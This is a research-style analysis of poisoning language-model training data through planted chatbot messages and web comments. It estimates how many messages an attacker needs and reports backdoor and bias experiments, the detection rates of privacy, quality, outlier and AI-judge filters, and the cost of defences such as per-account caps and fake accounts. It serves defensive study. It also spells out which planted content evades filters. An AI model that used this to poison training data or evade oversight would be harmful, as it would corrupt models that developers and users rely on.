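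Developers already have a practical reason to replace old replies. When Kleine Buening and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model on the original replies in a selection of WildChat conversations, its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9. Replacing those replies would remove any traits they carried, but the new replies could carry traits from the model that wrote them.

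## How many conversations would an attacker have to send?

If the developer of a very popular chatbot trained on a million randomly chosen messages a year, an attacker might have to send hundreds of millions to get 250 into the training set. A few hundred thousand might be enough if the developer used far more chats, or if its way of picking them happened to favour the attacker's. No large chatbot company publishes the figures that would show which estimate is closer. The best measurement so far comes from comments on web pages, another way for an outsider to plant text in training data.

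### How many web comments reach the training data

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the inclusion probability of a comment that a stranger leaves on somebody else's web page. They multiplied three probabilities:

*P*(include) = *P*(injectable) × *P*(captured) × *P*(not filtered)

A page is injectable if an outsider can add a comment to it. The comment is captured if it remains in the text after software strips out the page's menus and code. The page is "not filtered" if it then passes the developer's checks on language and quality.

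The researchers scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers use for pretraining, and found comments on 3.4% of them. To avoid posting on real sites, they took the archived copies and swapped existing comments for planted questions and answers, which averaged 37.5 words. They then ran the pages through tools used to build Dolma 3, the pretraining dataset for Olmo 3. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those passed the filters:

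0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

An attempt on a random page therefore has about a 0.13% chance of success, so getting 250 comments into the training set would take roughly 190,000 attempts. Most attempts fail because the page has no comment section, so the attacker would place only about 6,300 comments, each with a 4% chance of reaching the training set.

This estimate is probably too favourable to the attacker. It counts every page with comments as open to anyone, but in a separate count of 372,883 such pages, only 23% let people post without an account. It also doesn't account for moderators, and it assumes that the archive's software copies the page again after the attacker has posted. The target of 250 is doubtful too, because it comes from documents averaging 1,680 tokens, and a comment of 37.5 words has only about 50. Matching the total length of those documents would take about 8,400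 comments in the training set, so the attacker would have to post more than 200,000.

The pass rate also depends heavily on the filters. In *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), researchers tested three published pipelines on text from a tool that feeds deliberately flawed material to web crawlers. Between 0.1% and 50.8% of the text survived, depending on the pipeline. They also searched more than 443 million documents in FineWeb, a released pretraining dataset, for pages from another such tool. Common Crawl had saved 36 of these pages in the period they searched, and one had reached FineWeb.

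A single blocked step can rule out an attack route. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in archived pages and found no text adverts, because browsers load adverts separately from the page.

### Whether planted comments change a model

Graf and colleagues also pretrained models of five sizes on web text containing planted comparisons that favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. In the main experiment, each comparison looked like a chat transcript, with user and assistant labels. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on clean conversations.

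They measured how often a model assigned a higher probability to a statement favouring the attacker's choice than to the same statement with the names swapped. Models trained without planted text did so 51% to 57% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points the planted text added.

| Parameters | Before fine-tuning, 0.001% planted | Before fine-tuning, 0.1% planted | After fine-tuning, 0.001% planted | After fine-tuning, 0.1% planted |
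|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

Fine-tuning removed more of the bias from larger models. At the highest poisoning rate, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect and the largest about 14%. The two or three points left in the largest model could be noise, since the test had only 20 items for each pair of names. The trend is encouraging for developers, but even the largest model was tiny by current standards.

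The transcript format matters because raw chat logs would already have it. Before fine-tuning, transcripts worked about as well as plain text without labels. After fine-tuning, the largest model still showed a 2.6-point rise from transcripts and none from plain text, but this difference is also small enough to be due to chance.

At the lowest poisoning rate, 0.001%, the bias grew with the size of the model. The researchers trained each model on about 40 tokens of text per parameter, so the smallest model's data contained roughly 26,000 planted tokens at that rate and the largest model's contained 520,000. At a rate of 0.01%, or about 260,000 planted tokens, the smallest model's score rose by 9.5 points, close to the largest model's rise of 11.2 points at 0.001%. The amount of planted text therefore seems to have mattered more than its share of the data, even for a bias with no trigger. This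 is some evidence against the idea that ordinary data dilutes such biases, although web text may contain few direct comparisons of Citroën and Renault that could dilute this one.

### The steps a planted chat has to survive

The same method works for chats, with different steps:

*P*(include) = *P*(eligible) × *P*(kept) × *P*(sampled) × *P*(not filtered) × *P*(usable)

Each probability is conditional on the message passing the earlier steps. An attacker who needs *n* messages included has to send about *n* / *P*(include) messages.

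| Step | What it depends on | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible | The company's policy and the user's settings | Published policies; almost certain where training is on by default |
| Kept | How long the company stores chats, and whether it bans the account | Published periods, often 18 months or more; little on bans |
| Sampled | How many chats the developer uses and how it picks them | None for the largest chatbots |
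| Not filtered | Checks for privacy, safety, duplicates and quality | Some methods, but no pass rates for planted chats |
| Usable | The stage of training, and whether the old reply survives | Details for research models and a few products |

Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of sampling at a large company. It describes how Meta trained the models behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Users sent far too many messages for Meta to train on them all. The team first filtered the traffic for privacy and safety, then removed messages that were close in meaning to others. It kept a fraction *p* of the filtered data, but the paper doesn't give the value of *p*. The team then adjusted the mix of languages, purposes and conversation lengths, and limited any one character to 3% of the conversations.

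Even a message that got through all of this might not teach the next model what the attacker wanted. For supervised fine-tuning, Meta replaced the chatbot's last reply with the highest-scoring of several new ones, if that one was good enough.

But the earlier part of the conversation stays in the prompt and can influence the new replies. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues deleted all emojis from the replies before the reward model scored them, so using emojis could not raise the score. The average number of emojis still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The researchers conclude that the model was imitating the style of the conversation so far.

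Developers can also have a model paraphrase text before training on it. Graf and colleagues tested this on web pages using GPT-4o mini. A planted preference for one company survived in 65.3% of documents, but a meaningless trigger string survived in only 6.7%. If a developer paraphrased chats this way, a false claim about koalas would be much more likely to survive than a backdoor that depended on exact letters.

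### A worked estimate for ChatGPT's traffic

By mid-2025, people were sending ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. It had just over 700 million weekly users then. More recently, it grew from 1 billion to 1.2 billion users in two months, according to OpenAI's Adam Fry, quoted in Schwartz (2026), *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume*. If each user still sends as many messages as in 2025, the total is now about 4.3 billion a day, or 1.6 trillion a year. It may well be higher, since OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* reports that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than when they started.

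Suppose a developer with that much traffic picks one million messages a year at random for training. Each message then has a chance of about one in 1.6 million, and an attacker who wants 250 inclusions has to send some 390 million. More generally, the number to send is

*M* ≈ *nN* / (*Kw*)

Here *n* is the number of inclusions the attacker needs, *N* is the year's total traffic and *K* is the number of messages the developer uses. The selection ratio *w* is the chance that the developer picks a planted message, divided by the chance that it picks an average one. It equals 1 if the developer picks at random. The table shows how many messages the attacker has to send for 250 inclusions, assuming everyone's messages are eligible and the planted ones are usable.

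| Messages used per year | Selection ratio | Attacker's messages, at 2.5 billion a day | Attacker's messages, at 4.3 billion a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 | 230 million | 390 million |
| 1 million | 4 | 57 million | 98 million |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 230,000 | 390,000 |
| 1 billion | 1 | 230,000 | 390,000 |

The figure of one million is a guess. It is reasonable for post-training because it is close to the size of Tülu 3's fine-tuning set. But the target of 250 comes from pretraining, where a developer could use many more chats. A billion exchanges of the average length in WildChat would total about 740 billion tokens, which would fit easily into a dataset of 11 trillion. If a developer used a billion chats, the attacker would need to send only a thousandth as many conversations, even if the developer did not favour the attacker's messages.

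For a post-training set of a million messages, the better comparison is the experiment in which 50 to 90 examples taught a model to switch languages. At today's estimated traffic, an attacker would have to send about 80 to 140 million messages to get 50 to 90 of them into the set, even in the best case.

Strict filtering protects a fixed-size sample only if it removes planted messages at a higher rate than ordinary ones. If a developer discards 90% of both kinds and then draws its million messages from the rest, the planted share stays the same. In the web experiment, 5.5% of pages with planted comments passed the filter, compared with 7.2% of pages with their original comments. A similar gap for chats would raise the attacker's total from 390 million to about 510 million.

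### Selection rules that could favour an attacker

Developers have good reasons not to pick chats at random. The model already handles most requests well, so training on more like them teaches it little. For reinforcement learning, Nie and colleagues preferred prompts whose replies received low or widely varying reward scores.

Rules like this can favour some messages by accident. When the team picked prompts by their average score, role-play and romantic conversations took up four times their normal share. These conversations tended to be long, and the reward model gave long conversations lower scores whether or not they were difficult. The team switched to picking prompts by how much the scores varied. The measured fourfold increase is far below a thousandfold, but it applies to whole categories of conversation. A narrower kind of message could gain more.

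Even if a developer takes all its data from one group of conversations that makes up a share *g* of the traffic, messages in that group are only 1/*g* times as likely to enter the training data as the average message. A thousandfold advantage therefore requires a group that makes up no more than 0.1% of the traffic, such as conversations in an uncommon language, on a specialised subject, or that users had rated or complained about. A developer might well concentrate on groups this small, but each common reason for doing so also creates a problem for the attacker.

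**Rare requests.** Suppose a developer sorts 10 million messages into 10,000 topics and takes ten from each. The average topic has 1,000 messages, so a message in a topic of that size has a 1% chance of being chosen. If a topic has only ten messages, the developer takes all of them, so a few planted there are 100 times as likely to be chosen. But if the attacker sends 10,000 messages on that topic, the developer still takes only ten, and at least 9,990 of the planted messages are left out.

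**Difficult requests.** Harmless-looking planted text tends to come in easy requests. A chatbot asked to shorten the koala paragraph will do it about equally well every time, so the reward scores hardly vary. A developer looking for difficult prompts would probably skip that request, so its selection ratio would be below 1.

A developer that selects a conversation because the reply was bad usually wants to replace that reply, so the attacker's request enters the training data without the reply the attacker obtained.

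### Sending chats compared with posting comments

Whether sending chats or posting web comments takes more work depends mostly on how many chats the developer uses. If the developer picks a million messages at random, the attacker would have to send about 390 million chats, compared with some 6,300 web comments, or 200,000 comments if total length is what counts. If the developer uses a billion chats in pretraining, the attacker would need 390,000, and each could be much longer than a typical comment. The two routes would then take broadly similar effort.

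Chatbot companies limit how much each account can send, and the limits vary by plan. If an account could send 100 messages a day, sending 390 million messages in a year would take about 10,700 accounts, and sending 390,000 would take about 11. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how three Chinese AI companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, aiming to copy its abilities by training on its answers. An attacker facing random selection would need about 24 times as many exchanges.

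Traffic on that scale is hard to hide from the company that receives it. AI News' *Anthropic Claude faces industrial scale AI model distillation* reports that the volume, structure and focus of the copying campaigns' prompts set them apart from normal use, and that Anthropic traced the campaigns through IP addresses and request metadata. Even simple rules can pick out heavy senders. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) removed IP addresses from the WildChat data if they had more than 161 conversations or appeared in too many places or languages. The rule eliminated 3,099 addresses and 677,000 conversations, leaving 2.5 million conversations from 1.8 million addresses. Its purpose was to exclude shared networks, so a company using such a rule against attackers would also lose many honest users' chats.

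A smaller campaign would stand out much less. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) describes a study of 300 regular ChatGPT users who had held 138,231 conversations, or about 460 each. At that rate, 390,000 one-message conversations would look like the combined history of about 850 such users. Eleven accounts sending 100 messages a day each would be much more conspicuous, so an attacker faces a trade-off between opening more accounts and using each one more heavily.

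Comments are spread over thousands of websites, and no single company sees them all. But readers can report a comment and moderators can delete it, whereas asking a chatbot to shorten a paragraph about koalas breaks no rules. If the chatbot company later becomes suspicious of an account, it can still remove all of that account's chats before training. A developer using web text has no comparable way to find every comment by the same person.

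An attacker also knows more about the web route. Several developers have released their filtering tools, so anyone can test a comment before posting it, while someone sending chats can't run such a test. Common Crawl's public index shows which pages it has saved. This knowledge may help little in practice. When Graf and colleagues had GPT-4.1 revise planted comments over several rounds, using feedback from the filters, the comments did not survive significantly more often.

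A comment in Common Crawl can reach every developer that uses the archive, whereas a chat normally reaches only the company that runs the chatbot. But a chat can enter post-training directly, while a web comment's effect on pretraining usually has to be strong enough to survive later fine-tuning. Developers would also find it harder to give up chats than comments. Graf and colleagues suggest stripping comments from web pages before training, which would leave the articles intact, but a developer that stripped out users' messages would lose the requests it wanted to learn from.

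## Which planted conversations do filters catch, and which do they miss?

Filters catch planted conversations that look strange, abusive or repetitive far more often than ones that read like ordinary chats. Developers built most filters for other purposes, such as protecting privacy or removing junk, and a planted conversation that politely asks for a paragraph to be shortened would pass nearly all of them. When Draganov and colleagues screened training data by comparing word frequencies, they found every example that contained an odd trigger word, but only about one in twenty examples of their own subtler attack.

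The order of the filters varies between developers, but cheap automatic checks usually come first and expensive review comes last.

### Account checks

Before examining any text, a company's abuse team can look for accounts that share payment details or network addresses, send messages around the clock or repeat each other's prompts. Companies use these checks against spam, fraud and attempts to copy their models.

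Account checks can catch planted text no matter how believable it is. If a company bans a group of accounts and discards their chats before training, it removes the plausible claims along with the strange triggers. But someone who uses one paid account to mention hibernating koalas a few times a week looks like any other customer.

### Privacy filters

Privacy filters, which developers describe more openly than other filters, look for personal data, not for attempts to influence the model. Simple versions search for patterns, such as the format of a phone number. Detecting names usually requires a trained model, because "Rose" can be a person or a flower. The software then deletes what it finds or replaces it with a placeholder.

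The koala claim and "marmalade Tuesday" contain no personal data, so a privacy filter leaves them unchanged. The filter could stop a backdoor by accident if the trigger were a person's name, as in the James Bond experiment. It might also misclassify Larkfield, the invented pencil brand, as a surname and delete the word the attacker wanted the model to learn.

Privacy measures can also make poisoning harder to detect. If a developer strips account identifiers early, later filters can't link forty chats about koalas to one person.

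Outsiders can't easily tell whether a large chatbot company also screens stored chats for poisoning, because companies don't explain in their policies how they prepare chats for training. Banerjee and Aarne advise developers to keep their filtering algorithms confidential, since attackers who understand a filter can design data to get past it. A company's silence about screening is therefore weak evidence that it does none.

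### Copies and low-quality text

To find near-duplicates, software often breaks each text into short overlapping runs of words. If *A* and *B* are the sets of runs from two chats, their similarity is

*J* = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

Suppose two koala messages contain 100 distinct runs between them and share 80 of them. Their similarity is 0.8, so a developer with a threshold of 0.7 would keep only one message.

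Removing duplicates works well against copied text but poorly against varied text. *Anti-AI in the Wild* examines pages that Common Crawl had saved from three sites set up to trap or mislead AI companies' crawlers. One site reused a small pool of pages under many addresses, and its 179 saved pages contained only 55 distinct documents. The other two sites generated new text for each page, and removing duplicates would have eliminated only 16 of their 525 pages. In the web-comment experiment by Graf and colleagues, a duplicate filter did not change how many planted comments survived. A filter that compares meanings, like the one Meta used for its AI characters, would also remove some reworded versions of the same request.

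Quality filters combine simple rules, such as limits on length and repetition, with classifiers trained to recognise good writing. They can remove a lot of text without singling out the planted part. Of the pages with planted comments that Graf and colleagues tested, 28.8% passed the simple rules, 40.4% of those passed the language check, and 47.1% of the pages still left passed the quality classifier. Pages with their original comments passed the filters only slightly more often overall.

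Poison Fountain, a service that feeds flawed text and code to crawlers, provides the clearest evidence that these filters select for form rather than accuracy. *Anti-AI in the Wild* checked a sample of the service's code by hand and found faults, such as broken logic or misused functions, in 66.5% of the documents. A published filtering pipeline kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. Of the checked documents that the pipeline kept, 65.2% were faulty, so filtering barely changed the share of faulty documents.

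The pipelines for ordinary text removed more of Poison Fountain's output, but mainly through a formatting rule that removed genuine technical documentation at an even higher rate. A classifier meant to rate educational value gave Poison Fountain's flawed text a higher average score than real web text, 1.21 against 1.14.

Quality filters would probably do better against the poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' main pretraining experiment, because each document contained several hundred random tokens. A koala chat with a clear request and a tidy reply has no comparable noise for a filter to detect.

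### Safety classifiers

A safety classifier, which detects content such as threats or instructions for making weapons, would remove many chats written to plant abuse or dangerous advice directly. It would probably not flag a false claim about koalas or a compliment to a pencil, because neither contains that kind of content.

Acceptable wording can also conceal a harmful goal. Xia, Shang and Zhang (2026), in *Interactive Backdoor Attacks in LLM-Based Proactive Dialogue Systems*, planted a backdoor in models that offer psychological counselling. After a trigger, the models steered people towards the attacker's preferred treatment, in some versions over many turns. The filters the researchers tested on the training data missed nearly all the poisoned dialogues. The researchers assumed the attackers had more control than a chat user, with two people working together to write both the client's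 and the counsellor's words.

*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) showed more generally that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

Screening messages works against some attacks. *Adaptation or Poisoning?* (2026) describes attacks through ordinary chat on models that update their parameters during a conversation. Input screening flagged every series of attack messages before the final request. The screen had several chances to catch each attack, whereas a person planting content for a future model can spread it over unrelated conversations. A perplexity-based detector missed every successful attack on one of the models.

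### Statistical outliers

Outlier detection assumes that planted examples differ measurably from the rest. One way to look for a difference is to train a model briefly and check which examples have unusually high loss, meaning the model predicts them poorly.

Wan and colleagues tested filtering by loss on their James Bond attack, in which negative texts carried positive labels. After the model had made two passes through the data, removing the 6.3% of examples with the highest loss removed half of the planted ones. Retraining on the remaining data lowered the attack's success rate from 92.8% to 35.2%, and accuracy on ordinary examples fell by 3.0%. But after six passes the model had learned the wrong labels, so removing half of the planted examples would have required discarding 53.2% of the data.

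The method depends on the planted answers being surprising, and so having a high loss. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports that poisoned data offered by an attacker as a way to raise benchmark scores had a lower loss than clean data after two passes. A detector that flags high-loss examples had an AUROC of 0.029 on one task and 0.000 on the other two. AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a random poisoned example as more suspicious than a random clean one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

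A score near zero means that reversing the ranking would separate the two groups almost perfectly. But a developer who doesn't know what the attack looks like can't tell which end of the ranking to discard, and discarding both ends removes more good data.

In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) tested outlier detection on an attack with a different purpose, which was to make a model reveal questions that other users had contributed. In one version, the attacker types requests and the chatbot writes everything else, so the attacker is in nearly the same position as a chat user. This version raised the share of other people's questions that the attacker could recover almost word for word from 2.38% to 3.49% in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The share was 8.44% when the attacker wrote both sides of the conversation. Furukawa and Oprea trained the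 model on users' words as well as replies, and masking the users' words reduced the leakage.

The filter tests used the stronger version, with 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 ordinary ones. The best detector, CVDD, learns what normal text looks like and flags departures from it. When applied to the replies, it caught 38.8% of the poisoned examples, and 36.9% of the examples it flagged were poisoned. In five of the ten combinations of detector and text tested, the detector caught nothing. The poisoned examples were sensible, harmless and on topic.

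Draganov and colleagues tested four methods that search for unusual groups in numerical representations of the text. After filtering, GPT-4.1 Mini still named the attacker's chosen subject in 30% to 82% of its answers. The test was harsh because every example in their main datasets was poisoned, so there was no clean majority to compare the poison against. It doesn't show how well these methods would find a few planted chats among a million.

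*TraceGuard* (2026) gets better results, combining several signals to find poison in multimodal data, such as images with captions. It caught at least 90.0% of the poisoned examples in each of 19 datasets, but flagged up to 16.2% of the clean ones. It is unclear how well the approach would work on chats, which have no image to compare with the text.

### Review by a model or a person

A developer can ask an AI model to read each chat and judge whether it looks like an attack. The judge that Draganov and colleagues used caught every poisoned example when the attack relied on an odd trigger word. When the attack planted hidden preferences instead, the judge caught at most 1.2% of the examples, and a full description of the attack raised this to only 5.8%. A description helped more when the text itself revealed the subject. In another attack, which used text about Israeli dishes, the judge removed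 every poisoned example when given a description of the attack, while the word-frequency method removed none.

Furukawa and Oprea's judge did worse than random selection. It flagged 4.1% of the poisoned examples and, as its precision implies, about 4.6% of the ordinary ones.

People can do better if they have time and know which errors to look for. Three researchers who checked Poison Fountain's output for faulty documents scored 0.92 for agreement with each other, on a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Six AI models given the same instructions scored between 0.16 and 0.57 for agreement with the researchers. But the researchers read only 322 documents, and reading a million chats at one minute each would take nearly 17,000 hours.

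Even careful reading can't reveal an attack if nothing in an individual chat is wrong. Wan and colleagues point out that their correctly labelled examples would pass a human check. A true but flattering answer about Larkfield pencils could pass too, because it contains nothing false.

A reviewer can look for patterns across the whole dataset and test what a model learns from it. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) gave an AI auditor eight harmful fine-tuning datasets that basic content moderation had missed, and five harmless ones. When the auditor could only read the data, it detected 23.1% of the attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1%. When it could also question and test the model before and after fine-tuning, it detected 56.2%.

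These rates apply to whole datasets, not to individual chats. The 1% is also rough, since it comes from one false alarm in 100 audits of the five harmless datasets. In most cases the attackers supplied the entire dataset, so their influence on the model was much easier to see than a chat user's would be.

### Rewriting

Developers usually have a model rewrite text to improve the writing, but this also removes exact wording while mostly keeping the meaning. In a test by Graf and colleagues, paraphrasing destroyed most trigger strings. Random characters survived in only 1.2% of documents, while the harmful answers that came with the triggers survived in 70.0%. A model could still learn something harmful from such text, but it would rarely learn to connect it to the trigger.

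Paraphrasing was less reliable against hidden preferences. After Draganov and colleagues had another model rewrite every reply, GPT-4.1 Mini named Ronald Reagan as a favourite 24% of the time, down from 78%, but it named the United Kingdom 52% of the time, up from 36%. Writing new replies from scratch, as many developers do with old chats, removes more than paraphrasing because it discards the old reply's meaning as well as its wording.

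### Why a false claim is harder to catch than a strange trigger

A trigger made of odd characters is rare in ordinary text, so a developer can find it by counting words, without understanding what the attacker wants. It also has to appear repeatedly for the model to learn it, which makes it easier to spot. Triggers that depend on meaning or style, which Fendley and colleagues distinguish from fixed strings, are less conspicuous.

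A filter can't tell from the wording alone that "Koalas hibernate in winter" is false, because the words and their order are ordinary. It needs correct information about koalas, and even that isn't enough to identify an attack, because harmless chats can contain the same claim. A child might believe it, a novelist might want it in a story, and a teacher might include it in a true-or-false quiz. A chat in which the assistant corrects the claim also contains those words and is useful for training. A developer that removed every chat containing a false statement would lose many of the examples that teach a model how to respond to mistakes.

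A bias can be even harder to catch, because "Larkfield pencils are pleasant to draw with" may not be false. However, a word count can reveal an obscure brand more easily than a claim about a familiar animal. If almost nobody mentioned Larkfield last year and 300 chats praise it this year, the name stands out.

Poisoned data is also easier to find when developers know what to look for. Banerjee and Aarne suggest listing a few especially harmful behaviours, such as writing insecure code, and searching for examples that could teach them. They consider this easier than trying to recognise all poisoned data. It would help catch conversations that teach dangerous medical advice, but few developers would think to search for ones about koalas.

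### What false alarms cost

Suppose a developer has a million chats, of which 250 are planted. A filter catches 95% of the planted chats and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones. It removes about 238 planted chats and about 10,000 good ones. The probability that a flagged chat is planted is

*P* = *rπ* / [*rπ* + *f*(1 − *π*)]

where *r* is the detection rate, *f* the false-alarm rate and *π* the planted share. Here that gives 2.3%, so only about one flagged chat in 43 is planted.

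The next table applies measured rates to the same million chats. The studies used different data and much higher poisoning rates, so the results show the scale of the trade-off but don't predict how the detectors would perform on real chats. The false-alarm rates for Furukawa and Oprea's detectors are calculated from their reported precision and recall.

| Detector and target | Source | Planted examples caught | Good examples flagged | Planted chats left, of 250 | Good chats lost |
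|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter in the example | None | 95% | 1% | 12 or 13 | 10,000 |
| Word frequencies, odd trigger | Draganov and colleagues | 100% | 0.0% | 0 | Fewer than 500 |
| Word frequencies, hidden preference | Draganov and colleagues | 4.1–5.1% | 3.6% | 237–240 | 36,000 |
| CVDD, data-leaking attack | Furukawa and Oprea | 38.8% | About 1.3% | 153 | 13,000 |
| AI judge, data-leaking attack | Furukawa and Oprea | 4.1% | About 4.6% | 240 | 46,000 |
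| Perplexity, poisoned test questions | *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* | 2.8% | Up to 5% | 243 | Up to 50,000 |
| Combined signals, multimodal data | *TraceGuard* | At least 90% | Up to 16.2% | At most 25 | Up to 162,000 |

The 10,000 good chats the filter removes are only 1% of the collection. The developer of a popular chatbot has far more chats than it needs and can easily replace them. It can also set the flagged chats aside for people to read. At one minute each, that would take about 170 hours, or roughly a month's work for one person. The 12 or 13 planted chats that remain are far fewer than the 50 to 90 examples that taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages.

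False alarms are harder to accept if they fall on one group. A filter that wrongly flags 1% of all chats could be removing half the chats in a language that makes up 2% of the collection. The next model might then become worse in that language, and no one could tell from the overall false-alarm rate.

A developer also needs to verify that its filter catches 95%. Banerjee and Aarne recommend planting known malicious samples and checking whether the filter removes them, but this measures performance only against attacks the developer has thought of.

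An attacker can respond to a filter by sending more planted chats. If the filter removes 95% of them, getting 250 through takes about 5,000. Banerjee and Aarne make a similar calculation for web text and conclude that even a filter that catches 99.9% of poison might not be enough, because the poison needed would still be a tiny share of the training data. Sending more is harder with chats. Under random selection, the earlier estimate of 390 million messages would rise to about 7.8 billion, all sent through accounts that the chatbot company can monitor.

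## Can a developer limit how much any one user influences the model?

A developer can easily limit how much one account contributes to a training set, but limiting one person is harder because a person can open many accounts. These limits don't depend on recognising planted text, so they apply equally to strange triggers and to requests that look ordinary.

### Caps on each account

The simplest limit is a cap on prompts per account. OpenAI allowed at most 200 per user in InstructGPT's data, according to Ouyang and colleagues, so one account could supply at most 0.64% of the 31,144 prompts in the reinforcement learning set. Chen and colleagues tested their attack through prompts at shares as low as 1%. To reach that share, an attacker would have needed 312 prompts and therefore two accounts. The supervised fine-tuning set had only 12,725 prompts, so a single account could have supplied 1.6%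 of it if all 200 of its prompts had gone there.

OpenAI also split its training and test prompts by user ID, so no account's prompts appeared in both sets. Otherwise, a model could have been tested on the same attacker's planted prompts it had learned from, which might have inflated its score. Someone with two accounts could still have had prompts in both sets.

The same cap gives more protection in a larger dataset only if the attacker needs a fixed share of the examples, rather than a fixed number. With a cap of *c* examples per account, an attacker who needs a share *ρ* of *N* examples must use *ρN*/*c* accounts, and one who needs *n* examples must use *n*/*c*, both rounded up. For the second case, the table uses 90 examples, the upper end of the range that taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages.

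| Training set | Accounts for 1%, cap of 200 | Accounts for 1%, cap of 10 | Accounts for 90 examples, cap of 200 | Accounts for 90 examples, cap of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31,144 | 2 | 32 | 1 | 9 |
| 1 million | 50 | 1,000 | 1 | 9 |
| 100 million | 5,000 | 100,000 | 1 | 9 |

A cap of 200 would therefore do little against a backdoor that needs the same number of examples regardless of the dataset's size. The cap has to be well below that number to make a difference.

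Lower caps discard more data from honest users. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to making private synthetic data, suggests starting with a cap at the median number of examples per user, so that at least half of users lose nothing. Customers in InstructGPT's reinforcement learning set supplied about six prompts each on average. A cap of six would have raised the number of accounts needed to supply 1% of a set that size from two to 52. Only heavier users would have lost data, but their requests may be the most useful for training.

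The effect of a cap also depends on when the developer applies it. In the earlier estimate for a chatbot with ChatGPT's traffic, the developer picks a million messages from 1.6 trillion a year. An account that sent 100 messages a day would have only about a 2% chance of getting one into that sample, so a cap applied after sampling would almost never remove anything. The developer could instead pick a million of its 1.2 billion users and take one message from each. Every account would then have a one in 1,200 chance of inclusion, no matter how much it sent. An attacker who wanted 250 inclusions would need about 300,000 accounts, compared with 10,700 under the original estimate. However, each account would have to send only one message, which would make its traffic look less suspicious.

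### What fake accounts cost

Many online platforms send a code to a phone number to try to stop people from opening accounts in bulk. Sellers of verifications get around this with large banks of SIM cards. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) describes an index of their prices for more than 500 platforms, including social networks, shops and dating apps. In the year to July 2025, one verification cost $0.26 on average with an American number, $0.10 with a British one and $4.93 with a Japanese one.

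At those prices, verifying 300,000 accounts would cost $78,000 with American numbers and about $1.5 million with Japanese ones. These sums only give a sense of scale, because the article gives no price for a chatbot account and some purchases fail. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large seller and more than 90% with another. A buyer must also keep the accounts from being banned until the developer collects its data.

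The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules requiring photo ID. A chatbot developer could also raise the price, for example by training only on chats from paying customers. If a subscription cost $20 a month, 300,000 accounts would cost $6 million for the first month. But the developer would learn nothing from free users, whose requests may be quite different from those of paying customers.

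A developer could also apply the cap to something harder to multiply than an account, such as a payment method. When Anthropic investigated the campaigns to copy Claude, it found groups of accounts with identical usage patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. A cap per payment method would have treated many of those accounts as one user. It would work less well against resellers who spread their traffic more carefully. One such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, mixed the copying campaign with unrelated customers' requests and replaced accounts as Anthropic banned them. With a cap of ten examples per account, 20,000 accounts could still contribute 200,000 examples.

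### Requiring many accounts to agree

A developer could also train a model on a pattern only after enough separate accounts have produced it. If the minimum were 100 accounts, praise for Larkfield pencils in 300 chats from three accounts would not qualify.

Anthropic uses minimums of this kind to analyse chats. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that reports what people use Claude for without showing analysts the conversations. A model first summarises each chat in a random sample, leaving out personal details. Software then groups similar summaries and discards any group with too few conversations or accounts. Another model writes a title and description for each remaining group, and a final check removes any that still reveal private information.

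Clio is an analysis tool and does not select training data. According to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, the company uses it for research, for studying how people use its products and, in a separate version, for safety work. Clio's minimums protect privacy by hiding anything that only a few people discussed.

The technique would be affordable for training data too. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that analysing 100,000 conversations with Clio costs $48.81. In a test on 19,476 synthetic chats, Clio assigned 94% to the right broad category.

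Sorting chats by subject alone would not stop a planted claim, because a group called "Answer questions about Australian animals" might contain an attacker's chats about hibernating koalas along with chats from thousands of honest users. The developer would have to apply the minimum to the claim itself. That would block a falsehood invented by one person, but it would also block true information that only one expert had mentioned, and it would not block a common misconception. A minimum that was easy to reach in English might also exclude most of what people discussed in a rarely used language.

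The safety version of Clio lets authorised staff trace a group of similar chats back to the accounts behind it. Anthropic used it to find and ban a network of automated accounts generating spam for search engines. A similar search could find a few hundred accounts that kept mentioning the same pencil. Tamkin and colleagues keep the number of groups secret because it could help someone work out how much coordinated activity would go unnoticed.

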